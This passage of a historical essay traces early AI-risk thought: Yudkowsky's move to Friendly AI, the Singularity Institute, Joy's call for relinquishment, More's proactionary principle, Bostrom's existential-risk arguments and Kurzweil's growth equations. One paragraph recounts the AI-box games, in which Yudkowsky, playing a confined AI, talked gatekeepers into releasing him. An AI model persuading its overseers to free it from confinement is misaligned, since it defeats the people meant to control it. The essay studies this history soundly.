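But a definition can't show which minds engineers can build, and a philosopher who thinks that moral truths motivate anyone who fully understands them will say that a superintelligence would eventually act morally. Even if intelligence and goals are independent, it doesn't follow that a superintelligence would be indifferent to people by default. That conclusion also requires that only a small fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, and that builders are unlikely to give a system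 one of those goals without trying to. People who accept the thesis but reject doom usually dispute the second claim, which is about engineering.

The idea was also not new to the Extropians. Bostrom's 1998 comments, which described a superintelligence that was content to make park benches, already relied on it when Yudkowsky was still in a hurry to let the machine decide what to value. The movement as a whole therefore never taught the young Yudkowsky's faith in wise machines, though it did teach his hostility to regulation.

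### From seed AI to Friendly AI

The change took several years, and Yudkowsky took up Friendly AI before he had abandoned the old premise. "Coding a Transhuman AI", the technical companion to the Plan, first appeared in 1998. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called it a 200K tome and based his guesses about life after the Singularity on it. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he rushed out a second version on 18 May 2000, in time for a Foresight Institute gathering. The new version persuaded him that building the AI would be easier than he had thought. That September he marked large parts of the Plan obsolete, since a private team might now be able to write a seed AI without the open-source effort or the new industry.

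On 18 April 2001 he released a first version of "Creating Friendly AI", a book-length treatment of how to design a benevolent goal system. The surviving text of the Principles is a revision dated the following day, so some of its wording must be later than January 2000. It shows his views partway through changing. He now wrote that the link between superintelligence and ethics was "probably true", that it was unknown whether this would amount to kindness as people understand it, and that the invention of Friendly AI had made things more complicated. He still wanted the ultimate good, whatever it turned out to be, but would choose endless growth for every human being if there was none. Friendly AI at this stage looks like a precaution in case there was no objective morality for the machine to discover.

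He still saw the smarter mind as a philosopher. He explained that Friendly AI emphasized matching or exceeding human philosophical ability, and he was wary of building in one particular kind of altruism. He also mentioned a version based on volition, in which an enormously powerful machine would respect the choices of every individual.

That version led to "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", which he wrote around May 2004 under the title "Collective Volition". It proposed, roughly, that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and should act where those wishes agree. A superior intelligence still does the moral thinking, as in 1996, but now it starts from human wishes, and only because its designers told it to. People's wishes might not agree even after all that thinking, which is a problem the earlier view didn't have.

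Timelines dates Yudkowsky's realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003. The Last Invention instead has him suddenly realising that the logic shows AI to be uncontrollable, which merges two conclusions he reached years apart. In the early 2000s he decided that benevolence had to be designed, but he thought he could design it.

### The Singularity Institute and SL4

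Yudkowsky had proposed a non-profit in the Plan, and had been looking for somebody else to found it because he thought he had the wrong personality. On 27 July 2000 he set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, who later took the name Atkins. American charities state a primary purpose on their tax forms, and Timelines records how the wording changed:

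| Years | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | Develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI, and foster a research community |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, and make humanity likelier to survive future technology |
| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", through research and advice, and build one only "as necessary" |

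The word "Friendly" in the first purpose does not necessarily contradict the story that the institute was founded to speed AI up. A charity files its form after the year has ended, so Yudkowsky may well have been working on "Creating Friendly AI" when the institute first wrote the phrase down. The first purpose was still to "create" the machine. Building it went from the whole mission to the last of four items in 2013, when the organisation renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By then, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues had described its aim in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* simply as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

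The institute's early projects fit the first wording. In July 2001, a month after Yudkowsky finished "Creating Friendly AI", the institute announced work on Flare, the programming language from the Plan. It cancelled the project in 2003. In April 2003 Yudkowsky was still asking for "extremely bright programmers", whom he hoped to attract with a book about rationality.

Meanwhile the singularitarians had started their own mailing list, for people who wanted to pool money, time and influence to bring about the Singularity. In its charter, *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) called the Extropians' list "as much as anything, the original parent". The first message to a second list, SL4, was sent on 6 February 2000. Its subjects included superintelligent AI and existential risk, and it was named after Shock Level Four, the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how much future technology a person is comfortable with.

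Neither list began with a quarrel. Yudkowsky posted the Plan to the Extropians on the day he published it. In the Principles, he traced singularitarian ideas to transhumanism and Extropianism, with their individualism and open dislike of authority. This written acknowledgement, from the founder of what later became the safety camp, is the kind of evidence needed to show that ideas passed from one movement to the other.

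### What others replied

In October 2000 Elaine Walker, an Extropian who did not want a new creed, urged the list to reread version 2.5 of the Extropian Principles. She had made that version part of her life, and she liked that it was short enough to chant and had grit. Yudkowsky replied that she seemed to care about the same qualities he did and sent her a link to the Singularitarian Principles. When he looked them over, he noticed that they needed revision.

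A more serious disagreement was over which technology to fear. Yudkowsky had come across the argument that nanotechnology was the key to the future and that a transhuman AI would inevitably exterminate humanity. Anyone who believed this had reached his later conclusion before he did. In 2000 he answered it only with the prisoner's dilemma, which gave the two sides a reason not to fight but did not address the danger itself.

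More expected people to merge with their machines, which suggested another answer, and he told The Last Invention that the list had settled on it. If people become the superintelligence, they bring their values with them and nobody has to write a goal system. This avoids Yudkowsky's problem only if the merger happens before a separate superintelligence is built. Yudkowsky had argued in the Plan that AI would be easier to develop than enhanced human intelligence, and if so, the separate machine would arrive first.

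Others hoped to keep a superintelligence confined. If it could communicate only by text from a sealed computer, its keepers could question it for as long as they liked before deciding whether to release it. Yudkowsky tested the idea by playing the AI himself and trying to persuade a gatekeeper to let him out. Nathan Russell let him out in March 2002, David McFadzean in July 2002 and Carl Shulman in August 2005. The players kept their conversations private, so nobody else knows what persuaded the gatekeepers, and three games can't establish how most people would behave. Still, the gatekeepers knew they were talking to a human, who was presumably less persuasive than a superintelligence would be.

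Robin Hanson raised the most lasting objection, which was about speed. He had argued in 1998 that improvements get harder as they accumulate. If so, people would have time to notice that a machine had the wrong goals and to correct it or build rivals to it. Hanson could accept that goals and intelligence are independent and still expect no catastrophe. He and Yudkowsky debated the objection at length in November and December 2008 without settling it.

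### Yudkowsky's own account

In September 2008 Yudkowsky began publishing a series of posts about his earlier self. *My Childhood Death Spiral* (Yudkowsky, 2008) traces his reverence for intelligence to his childhood. He recalls that his parents played down intelligence and praised experience, which a child can't have, and that when he questioned Judaism they told him logic had its limits. *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes his reading Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out* at the age of nine. Pournelle was answering people who predicted famine or feared nuclear power, and Yudkowsky learned from him who the good guys and the bad guys were.

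In the post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky asks why he didn't say "Stop" in 2001, after he had noticed the problem of Friendly AI. He thinks he flinched from admitting that he wasn't ready to start coding. Above all, he writes, he did not realise "on a gut level, that Nature was allowed to kill me". In *Beyond the Reach of God*, he illustrates the same thought with Conway's Game of Life, a simulated universe in which cells live and die by fixed rules. A loving God would step in before things became too awful, but the simulation's rules don't provide for any such intervention.

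Some of this can be checked, though nobody else can confirm what he felt on a gut level. His father's saying, that the present system would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry, also appears in the Plan, eight years before he retold it. The Plan also shows his eagerness to start coding, since it describes writing the AI as his primary task. But *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, the collected series, presents the posts as an illustration of irrational belief, and stories told for a moral tend to make the earlier self more foolish and the turning points sharper. By 2000, Yudkowsky had already thought about extinction and had planned for it in detail, including survival stations. He had missed that his own project might be the cause, which was a mistake about machines at least as much as a youthful sense of being immortal.

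### What he kept

His hopes for the future changed very little. In January 2002, well after the turn to Friendly AI, he asked in *Singularity Fun Theory* whether eternal life would be boring and how much fun the universe contained. In a talk for the Singularity Institute, replayed in The Last Invention, he asked whether humanity should stop here, with so many people in pain and "all those stars twinkling in the night sky". He also spoke of lives of quiet desperation, a phrase he had used in the Principles when he counted the 150,000 daily deaths. He still wanted to abolish death and leave the Earth, and still expected a superintelligence to do most of the work.

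One premise, about where values come from, explains the move from racing to designing, but not the later move from designing to stopping. In "Creating Friendly AI", Yudkowsky reviewed the available policies and gave a minus sign to relinquishment (giving the technology up) and a plus to selective support (backing some projects over others). The argument that a ban would leave the technology only to outlaws still stood. The discovery that intelligence and goals are independent even strengthened it in one respect, because a failed ban would now leave the first superintelligence to people who were unlikely to design it with care. But open competition rewards whoever spends the least time on design. To prefer a treaty to a race, Yudkowsky also had to conclude that Friendly AI was too hard to finish in time and that governments could enforce a ban, and that independence is no evidence for either.

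## Two rules for dangerous technology: the proactionary principle and the priority of existential risk

Bill Joy argued for relinquishment in Wired magazine in 2000, a year before Yudkowsky marked it with a minus sign. Joy was the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of Unix, so his alarm could not easily be dismissed as ignorance of computers. Max More answered him on behalf of the Extropians, and four years later turned his own position into a general rule, the proactionary principle. Nick Bostrom, who shared many of More's hopes, had proposed a different rule in 2002, which puts avoiding extinction first.

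### Joy's case for giving up research

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products could copy themselves, so that a single microbe or machine could become billions, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and large installations, but he expected that knowledge alone would soon be enough to use the new technologies destructively. A laboratory accident or one very angry person might then cause destruction that only a state could have caused before. He thought computers would be powerful enough for intelligent robots by about 2030, and his career trying to make software reliable had convinced him that people overestimate their ability to design things.

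Joy considered and rejected two other responses to the danger. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow the colonists. Eric Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological shield, a sort of immune system for the planet, but Joy pointed out that it could attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect. He concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, meaning limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

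Joy's precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, reasoning that they were hard to invent but easy to copy. An international convention followed in 1972. The example is less encouraging than Joy suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly continued a large weapons programme. He admitted that verification would be harder for technologies that companies develop for profit. Verification would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, some loss of privacy and trade secrecy, and scientists willing to report their own employers.

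M. E. Smith, a subscriber to the Extropians' list, predicted in March 2000 that many members would disagree with Joy's view that the end of humanity could and should be prevented. Another member replied by distinguishing the end of humanity from the end of "humanity as we know it". Someone who hopes to become posthuman fears the end of humanity but wants the end of humanity as we know it, and Joy's essay condemned both.

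### More's reply

More answered Bill Joy in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which appeared on 7 May. Eleven days later, More (2000) sent the argument to the press in *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*. He argued that relinquishment would not work and would be wrong even if it did.

More's practical argument was that six billion people would never all give up technologies with such medical and military value. Governments had failed to contain nuclear weapons, even though those are much easier to detect. If responsible people alone stopped, they would leave development to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". More therefore thought it "imperative to accelerate the development of advanced technologies in open societies", which would need the best knowledge to defend themselves. He accepted narrower limits that Ray Kurzweil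 had also suggested in his own reply to Joy, such as building nanomachines that stop working without some uncommon ingredient.

More conceded that "runaway" superintelligent AI was dangerous and that people needed to think harder about how to limit it. He had long expected people and machines to merge, and he now wanted to hurry the merger so that no separate machine power would arise. But his case for speed fits weapons better than AI. A country can prepare for an enemy's pathogen by studying pathogens, but building AI first doesn't protect a country if the danger is that one of its own laboratories loses control of the machine.

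More began his ethical argument by comparing Joy's case for relinquishment to Pascal's wager, in which believing in God requires little sacrifice and might avert an infinite loss. He said Joy had skewed the choice in the same way by assuming that relinquishment would sacrifice little, when people would die of diseases that the forbidden research might have cured. He called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity", meaning extinction one person at a time. He also said that mere survival was not enough for him. Even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, he wrote, it might not be the right choice for people who value knowledge and progress.

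### The proactionary principle

In February 2004, according to Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle*, the Extropy Institute held an online meeting called the Vital Progress Summit, at which the new principle took shape. Natasha Vita-More chaired it, and the keynote participants included Kurzweil and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey. The first version, by More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, has seven clauses, which in condensed form are:

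1. Freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity, so the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes a restriction.
2. Decision makers should judge risks by the available science, not popular perception, and allow for common biases.
3. Known and proven threats to health and the environment take precedence over hypothetical ones.
4. Technological and natural risks deserve the same treatment, with full credit for technology's benefits.
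5. The costs of a restriction include the opportunities people lose by abandoning a technology and the risks of whatever they use instead.
6. A restriction is worth considering only if the harm is both significantly probable and severe. If the activity also has benefits, the harm counts for less where people could adapt to it. Any restriction should be in proportion to the probable effects.
7. In choosing among restrictions, decision makers should put human "and other intelligent life" before other species, and human health before harm that is limited to the environment. They should also put immediate threats before distant ones, more certain before less certain, and irreversible before transient.

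More kept revising the text. Additions in the July version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), include keeping the process open to everyone affected and setting a trigger that makes decision makers reconsider a restriction later. That version gives the number of component principles as nine but lists ten. An "almost-final" draft posted to the Extropians that November corrects the number.

More wrote the proactionary principle in opposition to the precautionary principle. The 1999 Wingspread version of the precautionary principle says that people should take precautions against a threatened harm even before science has fully established cause and effect, and that the proponent of an activity must carry the burden of proof. More objected that this assumes the worst case, distracts from established dangers such as infection and hunger, treats regulation as harmless, and ignores the benefits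 of technology. He also thought that it puts the burden of proof on the wrong side and bypasses the common law, under which people are liable for the foreseeable injuries they cause. He claimed that if earlier generations had applied it widely, they would have had no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

These objections apply mainly to strong versions of the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration covers only "serious or irreversible damage" and calls only for cost-effective measures, which brings it fairly close to More's sixth clause. More knew this and still rejected the Rio version. The two differ on how much evidence a restriction needs. Under the Rio wording, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay, while More would consider restrictions only when there is a significant probability of harm.

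Under the principle, an agency may still restrict a technology once the sixth clause is met, and courts may hold developers liable for damage. Max More preferred compensation and repair to prohibition. In 2006 he listed further alternatives, including industry standards, self-regulation, published scorecards and pressure from socially responsible investors. He also feared that global regulation would impose the most restrictive country's policy on everyone.

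### Errors that allow no second trial

Max More wanted people to learn by acting, but Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that they can't learn to handle existential risks this way. People have learned to deal with fires, epidemics and car accidents because these happen often and leave survivors who can do better next time, but there is no second attempt after an existential disaster. Bostrom concluded that "our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error", and called for foresight and preventive action even if they required considerable moral and economic sacrifices. He called this a "proactive approach" two years before More named the proactionary principle.

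Bostrom first gave the paper as a talk at a gathering of Drexler's organisation, according to his note in Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*. In one of his scenarios, someone gives a badly programmed superintelligence a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He thought it misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%, though he called this a subjective opinion. Even at 1%, he wrote, the subject would deserve very serious attention. From this he derived a rule of thumb, which he named maxipok, that anyone acting for humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without an existential disaster.

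Bostrom also explained why markets might not supply enough protection. A company that reduces the risk of extinction benefits everybody, including people who paid nothing, so it has too little reason to spend the money. He wanted international cooperation to provide the rest. In the extreme case where a state refused to regulate a technology that would probably destroy everybody, he thought other states would be justified in using force, which is a much stronger measure than any in More's principle.

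Still, Bostrom disagreed with Joy. He thought that a technology with large commercial potential was probably impossible to stop, and that for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. He suggested instead influencing the order in which technologies arrive, which he called differential technological development. Governments and researchers would slow dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them, so that vaccines and sensors were ready before new biological weapons, and defences against nanotechnology were ready before anyone could attack with it. Max More had also called for defences, but he wanted to speed up the technologies themselves as well, whereas Bostrom wanted to slow the dangerous ones.

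In 2002 Bostrom included superintelligence among the technologies whose development should be sped up. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers "at some point no matter what", and that if it came before nanotechnology, it could help them survive nanotechnology. Developing nanotechnology first, he thought, would do little to make superintelligence safer. The young Yudkowsky had favored the same order. Both arguments have the same weakness, because delaying superintelligence would allow more years of design work, which might make the first one safer.

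### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with what looks like the most extreme case for speed that anyone could make. Stars are burning fuel that a more advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains 10¹³ stars, that a computer built around each could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷. The number of minds running at once would be

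10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If each mind lives for about a century, a century's delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ every second. For readers who doubt that a simulated person is a person, Bostrom repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star and still found a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

He then argued that a utilitarian shouldn't hurry, because there is also a chance of never colonising anything. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause lasts for years or decades. If a colonised supercluster would flourish for one billion years, raising the probability of getting there by one percentage point adds 1% of that, or ten million years, of expected flourishing. A delay removes at most its own length of flourishing, so it would have to exceed ten million years to outweigh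 the gain. The number of lives per second doesn't affect the comparison, since it multiplies the gain and the loss equally.

The result depends on valuing the distant future as much as the present. If people discounted future lives by 1% a year, a percentage point of safety would justify only a year or two of delay. As Bostrom noted, most utilitarians reject such discounting. Later writers kept his conclusion more than his starting point. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* observes that they typically use the phrase for the lives that extinction would prevent, while his title referred to what is lost through delay.

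The argument also assumes that it is good to bring more happy people into existence. On a person-affecting view, which values outcomes by their effect on people who exist now or will exist anyway, people who never exist lose nothing. Extinction would then be bad because it would cut about six billion lives short by an average of perhaps 40 years. Bostrom put that loss in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

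But people alive today might live to enjoy the benefits if technology stopped ageing in time. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the probability of this below about 1%, and even a small chance of billions of good years could be worth an enormous amount. On the person-affecting view, it matters that these particular people survive, and many will die of old age if progress is slow. Bostrom wrote that this should lead a utilitarian who holds the view "to emphasize speed of technological development", and to balance deaths from ageing against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everybody. His 2003 paper states More's complaint about serial extinction in utilitarian terms, though people now cite it for the opposite conclusion. Bostrom returned to the balance between these risks at length in a 2026 paper.

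### A six-month halt on training larger models

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. Suppose governments ordered such a halt. By Bostrom's first calculation, losing half a year out of a billion years would be worthwhile if the halt reduced the risk of extinction by more than one part in two billion. But the halt would be a mistake if it raised the risk at all, so a total utilitarian mainly needs to know whether it would raise or lower the risk.

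The person-affecting answer is less lopsided. Yudkowsky counted 150,000 deaths a day, which is about 27 million in six months. If the halt postponed an end to ageing and disease by the full six months, it would have to cut the risk that AI kills the eight billion people now alive by about a third of a percentage point to save as many lives as it lost. That is a lot to expect from a six-month halt, but not an absurd amount for somebody who thinks the risk is 10 or 20%.

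More's principle doesn't forbid the halt. The halt is short, covers one activity, and ends on a fixed date, which fits the later clause about reconsidering restrictions. But the halt's supporters would have to show that the danger has a "significant probability", which More didn't quantify. Bostrom multiplies even a small probability by what is at stake, whereas More's sixth clause rules out a restriction if the probability isn't significant, however much is at stake.

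The two rules differ on reversibility because More relies on people being able to repair what goes wrong. Joy had noted the difficulty in a footnote, quoting the writer David Forrest's point that no developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere. Courts couldn't compensate a species after its extinction either. *The rise of AI*, David Wood's (2023) reply to More, therefore supports learning from errors that cause local harm but not from errors that bring global ruin. More's seventh clause does favour preventing irreversible harm, but it also puts immediate threats before distant ones and more certain threats before less certain ones, and he didn't explain how to decide when these priorities conflict. A halt isn't perfectly reversible either, because the people who die during it stay dead and governments could keep extending it. Bostrom would count a permanent end to technological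 progress as an existential disaster.

The burden of proof is harder to meet for extinction than for ordinary harms. More's third clause gives precedence to known and proven threats, and human extinction can't be one, because no one would survive to record the first case. Bostrom would act on the best available estimate instead. But he wouldn't make the laboratories prove their models are safe, because he thought rules about who bears the burden easily become "unreasonably simplistic". Who gains from acting early also matters. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, point out that companies receive the benefits of greater productivity without bearing the full burden of the resulting contamination. An AI company is in a similar position, and it also knows more about its unreleased models than the critics who, under More's rule, would have to prove them dangerous.

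More expected regulators to err on the side of restriction, and told Wood in 2023 that a central AI agency would be prone to capture by the industry it supervised. Bostrom gave governments a larger role because he thought nobody else would pay for enough protection. Yet he agreed that bans are hard to enforce when a technology needs neither rare materials nor large plants. Training the biggest AI models currently requires many specialised chips in very large data centres, so a ban would be easier to police than one on the nanotechnology he had in mind. If More were still right that a halt would hold back only careful developers, the halt would also fail Bostrom's test, because it would make extinction more likely.

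## Ray Kurzweil on accelerating returns and AI peril, 2001 to 2026

Ray Kurzweil agreed with Bill Joy about how dangerous the new technologies would be and how soon they would arrive. He disagreed only with Joy's remedy, relinquishment, and had proposed narrower limits in his reply to Joy. Kurzweil was already a successful inventor who had developed a flatbed scanner and a reading machine for the blind, and he became the best-known advocate of the idea that people will merge with intelligent machines.

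The Extropians read Kurzweil closely. On 24 February 2001, J. R. Molloy copied one of his essays in full to their mailing list in case it vanished from the web. Kurzweil opened the essay by promising readers $40 trillion if they understood it, and another member, Hal, admitted that this had hooked him. A year later, Max More listed Kurzweil among his influences, alongside Hans Moravec, Marvin Minsky and Vernor Vinge.

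### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil presents the law as a claim about evolution in general. He argues that each stage of an evolutionary process produces more capable methods, which help create the next stage, so the process speeds up. He regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He adds that when a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in it, which further speeds up its development.

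He turned this into equations in an appendix to his next book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. Kurzweil assumes that computers improve in proportion to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives

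dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t).

Knowledge then grows exponentially, like money at compound interest, and computing power grows with it. Next he lets N, the total resources spent on computing, grow exponentially too, so that N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V:

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W, and so W = K exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)],

where K is a constant. This is a double exponential, in which the doubling time itself keeps getting shorter. In a dialogue with More three years earlier, Kurzweil had printed a different solution with time squared in the exponent, which grows more slowly than the double exponential he said it was. The 2005 version follows correctly from his assumptions.

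The assumptions are where the extrapolation comes in. Kurzweil doesn't derive the exponential growth of spending; he reads it off the past and puts it into the equations. He also treats the c's as fixed, so a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge. Robin Hanson's objection about diminishing returns applies here, and a small change to the equation shows how much depends on it. Suppose that dW/dt = Wᵃ and that W starts at 1:

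| Value of a | What it assumes | W after time t |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | Further advances get harder | (1 + t/2)² |
| 1 | Knowledge grows in proportion to itself | eᵗ |
| 2 | Advances strongly reinforce one another | 1/(1 − t), which is infinite at t = 1 |

At t = 10, knowledge has grown 36-fold in the first case and about 22,000-fold in the second. Kurzweil discusses the second and third cases in the appendix but not the first, which is the one Hanson had in mind. He rejects the third because he finds it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy, and because the historical data fit a double exponential.

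His data come from 49 calculators and computers built during the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. He estimated that matching the functions of a human brain takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and the curve he fitted to the data reaches that speed for $1,000 in about 2023. He allowed that simulating every neuron in detail might take 10¹⁹. On his curve that thousandfold increase postpones the date by only eight or nine years, so his forecast depends more on the curve continuing than on the brain's exact capacity.

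Kurzweil knew that no single method of making computers faster could last. He expected Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019, but he counted it as the fifth such method, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected a sixth, three-dimensional molecular computing, to replace it. The four earlier transitions are some evidence that another will follow, though the equations don't require one.

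His argument was weaker when he applied the law to progress as a whole. His claim that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000, assumes that the rate doubles every decade. If each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, the first contains 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. But nobody can measure progress in general the way they can measure calculations per second, and the choice of which inventions to count affects the result. *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, an appendix to a book on human enhancement, objects that his reasoning soon becomes absurd if readers take it literally. Kurzweil had said that the next twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen years, and the twenty years' worth after that would take seven. If the intervals went on halving, the total would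 be 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … = 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. Kurzweil invited this misreading, but his assumption of a doubling each decade doesn't imply it, because the intervals would shrink more slowly.

In the questions and answers for *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil said that biotechnology would peak in the second decade of the century and let people overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow ageing, which did not happen. He also expected effective models of the whole human brain by the mid-2020s, and neuroscientists still don't have them. AI has advanced quickly anyway, mainly because engineers trained neural networks on huge amounts of data. Kurzweil never claimed that copying the brain was the only route to human-level AI, so his predicted date of 2029 could still be right.

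### A wall or a surge

In the dialogue *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), More began by distinguishing three meanings of "singularity". The first was a wall across the future, as in Vinge's paper. The second, which he associated with Moravec, was a runaway acceleration by superintelligent machines, with no guaranteed place for humans. The third was a surge, in which technology transforms people quickly but in stages, at rates that never come close to infinite. In 1998 More had contrasted his surge with the singularity, but he now called it a kind of singularity, and the only kind he expected.

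Kurzweil accepted the surge as a description of his own view. He then showed, from an exchange with Moravec, how little separates it from the wall. Moravec had objected that inventions multiply one another's effects. A better algorithm might halve the computation a task needs, and a better circuit might double the computation a chip performs, so together they make the computer four times as useful. If computing power therefore grows exponentially with knowledge, the equations give

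V = −1/t,

with time counted up to zero. A million years before zero, V is tiny and barely changes, but it becomes infinite at zero. Moravec and Kurzweil agreed that this was too optimistic, since much new knowledge makes old knowledge obsolete, and that Kurzweil's proportional assumption was too pessimistic. If V grows only as the square of W, the equations still produce an infinity. Kurzweil concluded that the wall and the surge differ by "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions". This can also be read as a warning about the method, because the data can't easily tell apart assumptions that lead to such different futures.

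Max More thought Kurzweil's trend analysis was the most persuasive anyone had produced, but he didn't accept that it made the outcome inevitable. Companies had used computers for decades before they reorganised their work enough for productivity to rise noticeably in the 1990s. In his own consulting, More had watched expensive software projects fail because managers hadn't adapted employees' incentives to the new systems. He expected such "future shock absorbers" to keep slowing change until people understood their own minds well enough to alter them, and he thought the slower parts of society would hold back the faster ones. Kurzweil disagreed on the last point, saying that farmers who still plough with oxen haven't slowed microprocessor design.

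Their dates ended up close together. Kurzweil expected that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test by conversing indistinguishably from a person, and he had just made a public bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. He put the Singularity itself at about 2045. (The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* traces his forecast of the Singularity to his 2005 book, but he had already made it by 2002.) More guessed the middle of the century, with 2020 and 2100 as his outer limits.

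Their larger disagreement was about how much depends on what people do. More feared that people he called "Passive Singularitarians" would treat the Singularity as salvation and stop taking responsibility for the future. He had noticed advocates of long life who neither exercised nor ate well because they were counting on medicine to cure ageing in time. Kurzweil shared his dislike of passivity but thought that stopping progress was essentially impossible. He argued that two world wars hadn't noticeably changed the underlying trends, and that political and religious obstacles were like stones in a stream, which the water flows around. More replied that the obstacles matter to the people they hold up, such as a patient who dies because religious conservatives have delayed stem cell research. Kurzweil agreed that such delays were "temporary and local, but no less real and potentially deadly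 for many".

### Yudkowsky's three schools

In September 2007, on the blog of the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people kept mashing different ideas together into "Singularity paste". He separated them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to the rate of change | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart |
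| Event Horizon | Minds smarter than humans will make the future stranger than shinier gadgets could | The future after that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement, and superintelligence follows fast | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky thought that although the core claims supported one another, the strong claims mostly conflicted. Someone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending today's curve past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI must deny both that such minds are unpredictable and that progress will speed up sharply once machines are doing the thinking.

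The second conflict matters a good deal for safety. Kurzweil puts sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity because he thinks biotechnology, nanotechnology and brain interfaces will need time to mature. That would give people years to get used to the machines and merge with them. If the strong version of the intelligence explosion is right, the gap might last months or less, and whoever built the first machine would have to get its goals right beforehand. Kurzweil served for a time as a director of the Singularity Institute, whose founder disagreed with him about this. The two men therefore belonged to the same circle, but the directorship is little evidence of whether either persuaded the other.

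### No technical guarantee

In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that technological progress would "literally get out of our control," but he was fairly relaxed about this. He expected superhuman intelligences to seem like "transcendent servants" to people who stayed biological. He thought that satisfying those people's wishes would take only a trivial part of the machines' abilities, but gave little reason why the machines would serve them.

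He discussed the danger at much greater length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in a chapter on the "deeply intertwined promise and peril" of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He used "robotics" mainly to mean human-level AI. He rejected two broad kinds of relinquishment. He thought giving up technology altogether, as the Unabomber Ted Kaczynski wanted, was neither desirable nor possible. He thought giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology was hardly better, because nanotechnology results from many separate efforts to make things smaller, and a ban would drive the work underground, away from the responsible scientists who could build defences.

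Kurzweil did accept what he called fine-grained relinquishment, or giving up specific dangerous designs. His examples were nanomachines that can copy themselves in the natural environment and machines that carry their own instructions for copying. In the "broadcast architecture" proposed by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, each machine would instead need codes from a secure central server to reproduce. Kurzweil regarded safety regulation as a form of fine-grained relinquishment, and he thought short, well-defined moratoriums might sometimes be necessary. Geneticists had adopted one in the 1970s while they worked out rules for gene splicing, and he credited the resulting guidelines with thirty years free of reported accidents.

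Above all, Kurzweil wanted governments to spend heavily on defensive technologies. His model was the defence against computer viruses, where protective software had kept pace with new viruses and the damage remained a small fraction of the benefit of computers. He proposed spending tens of billions of dollars a year on similar protection, starting with antiviral drugs and a system to identify new pathogens quickly.

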